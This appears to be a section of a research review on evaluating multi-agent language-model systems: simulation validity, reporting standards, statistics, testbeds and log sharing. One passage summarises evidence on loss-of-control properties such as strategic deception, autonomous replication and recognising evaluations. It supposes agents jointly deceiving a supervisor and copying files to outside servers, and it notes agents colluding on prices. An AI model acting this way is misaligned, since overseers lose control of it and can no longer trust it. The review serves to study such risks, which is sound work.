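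The search could easily have missed relevant papers. OpenAI's o1 model screened the titles and abstracts of 500 papers and kept 85. One person then cut these to 29 and found three more through references and colleagues. To check o1, this person read 30 of the 500 and found that o1 had missed nothing relevant. But even if 10 of the 30 were relevant, o1 could still have missed up to 26% of the relevant papers.

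The instructions to o1 also specified papers that introduced a benchmark or evaluation framework. This probably explains why none of the five collusion papers was a pricing experiment, even though Fish and colleagues had released one in 2024. Five is a reasonable estimate of the number of collusion benchmarks, but it is too low for collusion research as a whole.

### Timing and emergent behaviour

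La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025) that builders of language-model groups ignore decades of research on software agents. They examined 112 benchmark papers from a public list and found that the vast majority represented the environment as text. In a separate search, they found only 22 works that used or discussed *asynchronous* agents, which act at their own pace instead of in turns.

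Making agents take turns helps a test give the same result each time, but it also prevents some failures, so the test can't measure how often they happen in a live system. For example, an agent may receive new data before it has finished with the last batch, or two agents may each wait forever for the other to release a file.

La Malfa and colleagues also looked at more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears only when agents interact. They report that "only a few" defined a clear way to measure it, while most described notable episodes. They don't say how many papers did define one or what they counted as clear, so readers can't check this finding.

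They acknowledge the objection that open-ended simulations are meant to produce surprises, and that scientists also study flocks of birds by observing them. Observation is a good way to discover a behaviour, but showing that interaction caused it requires a comparison, such as the solo versions that Fadel and colleagues ran.

### Validation of simulated societies

When agents stand in for people, researchers need to check that they behave like people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations in which several language-model agents represented humans and influenced one another. They began with five earlier surveys, followed up the references and searched the Scopus database in March 2025. They excluded systems built only to complete tasks.

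Fifteen of the 35 papers relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking whether the agents seemed believable. Fourteen used experts, paid online workers or language models as judges. Larooij and Törnberg consider this weak evidence, partly because people are bad at recognising AI-generated text.

Comparisons with real data could also test the wrong thing. Researchers often simulate social media to learn how a ranking algorithm affects users, but check whether the agents' posts read like human posts. For learning about the algorithm's effects, it matters more whether agents respond to one another as people do. Larooij and Törnberg call for *operational validity*, which means that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose.

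They also write that none of the studies did the necessary sensitivity analysis and that most relied on a single run. Wu, Peng and colleagues seem to contradict the first claim in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026). They found at least partial sensitivity analysis in 20 of the 21 studies they reviewed, which were drawn from leading AI conferences and highly cited work.

The reviews partly disagree because they use different standards. Both include WarAgent, a simulation of international conflicts. Its creators normally hid the countries' names, but they also tried revealing them and adding counterfactual information. Wu and colleagues count WarAgent as having a sensitivity analysis, but Larooij and Törnberg don't consider its checks sufficient. Wu and colleagues also say sensitivity analysis is becoming more common, but they give only one total for 2023 to 2025, which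 can't show a trend.

Fourteen of the 21 studies reviewed compared agents with human data or published findings. All 14 checked average behaviour, but only nine checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation among agents than among people. In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people but chose the less popular ones much less often than people did. Such a simulation might correctly predict the most common behaviour but miss the few unusual people who start a trend.

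### Which uses are legitimate before validation is complete

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. In the largest test they cite, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. After correction for measurement error, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople. Anthis and colleagues describe this as predicting 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 accounts for 0.91², or about 83%, of the variation.

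This result is still impressive, but it concerns individuals answering surveys on their own. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies that only generated survey answers, so the optimists and the critics are partly describing different research. Accurate individual answers don't guarantee accurate group behavior, as Granovetter's threshold example shows.

The two sides also disagree about how researchers may use a simulation before validating it. Anthis and colleagues accept simulations for pilot studies, which help researchers plan a study with people, and for exploratory studies, which suggest theories to test. They would wait for further progress before letting a simulation replace a complete study.

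Larooij and Törnberg accept early simulations as proofs of concept but doubt that these can contribute much to theory yet. They admire simple models such as Schelling's, in which people's preferences about their neighbours lead to segregation. Schelling's model doesn't need to resemble a particular city, because it is easy to see how it produces segregation. Language-model agents are much harder to understand, and Larooij and Törnberg don't think anyone has shown that the agents are realistic enough to compensate for that.

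Wu and colleagues take a middle position. They would allow qualitative claims about groups if the agents' average behaviour matches people's, but would be more cautious about claims about exact proportions or individual decisions.

Using a simulation for exploration is easy to defend if a study of real people or markets follows, because that study can show that the simulation's result was wrong. If no such study is possible, the simulation is the main evidence for its conclusion, and calling it exploratory doesn't make it more reliable.

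Pilot studies with simulated people can also lead researchers to recruit too few participants. Suppose a new rule changes people's offers in a negotiation by $2 on average, and the offers have a standard deviation of $8. A study needs about 250 people per group to detect this effect 80% of the time. If the simulated people's offers have a standard deviation of only $4, researchers relying on the pilot will calculate that they need only 63 people per group, and a study of that size would detect the effect only about 29% of the time.

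### Evidence on loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated evidence on eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They chose 19 studies, mainly for influence and relevance, instead of searching systematically. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 combinations of study and property.

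Three raters scored each combination for construct validity, external validity and *content validity* (whether a test covers all the important parts of a property). They chose between "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority usually decided the score. A single "insufficient" meant the evidence was labelled "speculative", even if the result was striking.

No combination had reasonable external validity; twenty-four received the middle score and one was rated insufficient. Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the danger.

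The ratings were only moderately reliable. All three raters agreed on 60% of scores, and any two agreed on about 73%. Raters gave the middle score 79% of the time, so any two would be expected to agree on about 64% of scores by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. A measure designed for ratings concentrated on one score gave 0.67. The raters could also see AI-written assessments of the studies, which may have made their scores more alike.

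Some of the verdicts may be out of date, because the studies tested models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues judged situational awareness, which includes recognising an evaluation, "weakly implausible". But Williams and colleagues found mentions of an evaluation in some of the written reasoning of GPT-5 models.

None of the eight properties is about interaction between agents. Uuk and colleagues warn that studying properties separately may miss how they reinforce one another. In a group, one agent might be good at deceiving a supervisor and another at copying files to an outside server, so the group could be dangerous even if no member had both abilities.

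### The experience of multi-agent reinforcement learning

Researchers who train groups of agents by trial and error ran into many of these problems earlier. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues manually annotated 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022 for *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022). A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported very different scores for the same algorithm, QMIX, on the same map of the video game StarCraft. The differences remained after the team accounted for the game version, training time and other reported details.

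The choice of maps could change the conclusion. Using data from an earlier study with five runs per algorithm, Gorsane and colleagues confirmed that QMIX beat VDN across 14 maps. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so researchers who choose after seeing the results have many chances to find a favourable set.

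Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard protocol to prevent this. They recommend fixed sets of tasks, complete reporting of settings, public code and *ablations*, which remove one component at a time to measure its effect. They also recommend pooling runs from several tasks when each run takes a lot of computing, and resampling the runs to estimate uncertainty.

One of their recommendations, the *interquartile mean*, suits performance tests better than safety tests. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging, so a few extreme runs can't dominate. Suppose that in 20 runs, a group scores 1 sixteen times and fails completely, scoring 0, four times. The ordinary mean is 0.8, but the interquartile mean is 1 because all four failures are in the discarded lowest quarter. Safety evaluators should report such failures separately.

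The data end in 2022, the year the protocol was proposed, so they can't show whether later papers adopted it. Coding newer papers by the same rules would help answer this, but the analysis would have to account for earlier trends. Ablations were already becoming more common, and about 60% of papers in 2021 included one.

### Testbed criteria and official guidance

Funders can influence an evaluation before it begins. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for proposals and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* both list the same five criteria for a testbed: scalability, high fidelity, external validity, safety and reproducibility.

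These aims can conflict. The newest hosted models are often the most realistic choice, but a provider may withdraw them. The call suggests making large groups affordable by using smaller models trained to imitate the most advanced ones. An evaluator should test these smaller models in groups as well as alone, because two models that behave alike against scripted opponents may behave differently with copies of themselves.

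Schmidt Sciences won't fund "toy systems", such as simple auctions and repeated games, unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. This is a sensible priority, but simple games are still useful because researchers can calculate a competitive price for the pricing test, which would be much harder for a realistic marketplace.

Official documents give less detail about testing. According to Uuk and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that need assessment, including loss of control. The Australian government funded a 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, which carries the name of the country's AI Safety Institute. The report distinguishes agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. It identifies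 multi-agent evaluation as a gap for researchers and standards bodies to fill, but does not commit the government to any action.

### Comparing the proposed rules

Some proposed rules rest on direct evidence, while others are closer to judgments about good practice:

| Item | Proposed rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and seeds | State the number of independent runs (Gorsane and colleagues) | Strong for stating it; any fixed minimum is a judgment |
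| Configuration | Report every setting and release the code (Gorsane and colleagues) | Strong: changing prompts or speaking order can change results |
| Co-players | Test with unfamiliar agents (Leibo and colleagues) | Strong: agents can behave very differently with strangers |
| Uncertainty | Report confidence intervals (Gorsane and colleagues) and variation in behaviour (Wu and colleagues) | Strong: averages can hide both noise and uniform behaviour |
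| Cost | Report it (Kapoor and colleagues) | Mostly judgment, though budgets can decide which method wins |
| Logs | Release them (Kapoor and colleagues) and develop shared logging methods (Schmidt Sciences) | Individual cases in which logs revealed hidden problems |
| Scope of claim | Match claims to the validation done (Wu and colleagues) | Evidence that simulations can mislead; where to draw the line is a judgment |

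Reporting rules should give co-players more attention than older rules did. Gorsane and colleagues wrote about agents that share a reward and usually train together. Agents from different companies may have conflicting goals and may not have interacted before, so a report should name the co-players and say why the evaluator chose them.

Reporting rules should require evaluators to explain how they chose the number of runs, rather than set a fixed minimum, which would be hard to justify. A hundred runs may be too few to detect a rare failure, even though five may be plenty for a very large effect.

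The evidence shows that leaving out these details can mislead readers, but not that a checklist would make published results more reliable. A conference could test whether it does by asking a randomly chosen half of its authors to complete one, then repeating a sample of experiments from each group.

### Cost and confidential logs

Reporting rules take little work to follow, because the evaluator already knows how many runs there were and which models took part. Rules that require more runs can be expensive to follow. At the prices Andon Labs reported for Vending-Bench 2, ten solo runs with each of three prompts would cost $3,120 for GPT-6 Sol and $14,280 for Claude Opus 5.5. Larooij and Törnberg blame high costs for the lack of sensitivity analysis. It is therefore reasonable to require full reporting from every evaluator but to match the number of extra runs to the claim being made, as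 Ye and colleagues propose for audits.

Confidentiality problems are harder to solve with money. Logs from a live marketplace may contain customers' personal details and companies' pricing strategies, and logs from cybersecurity tests may contain working attacks. Public transcripts can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the test.

A company can let outsiders inspect its logs privately, as OpenAI did with METR, but the findings depend partly on which logs the company provides. It could also publish the time, sender and recipients of each message without the content, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the full log. A regulator who later obtains the log could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it was complete in the first place.

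Sharing logs is even harder when agents belong to different organisations. A company that runs all four sellers in the pricing test can record everything they write, but if four companies run one seller each, none can see the others' private reasoning, and the marketplace operator may see only the prices. The companies would need to agree before trading starts on who may combine the logs, because a company whose agent has colluded will have little reason to hand over its logs afterwards.
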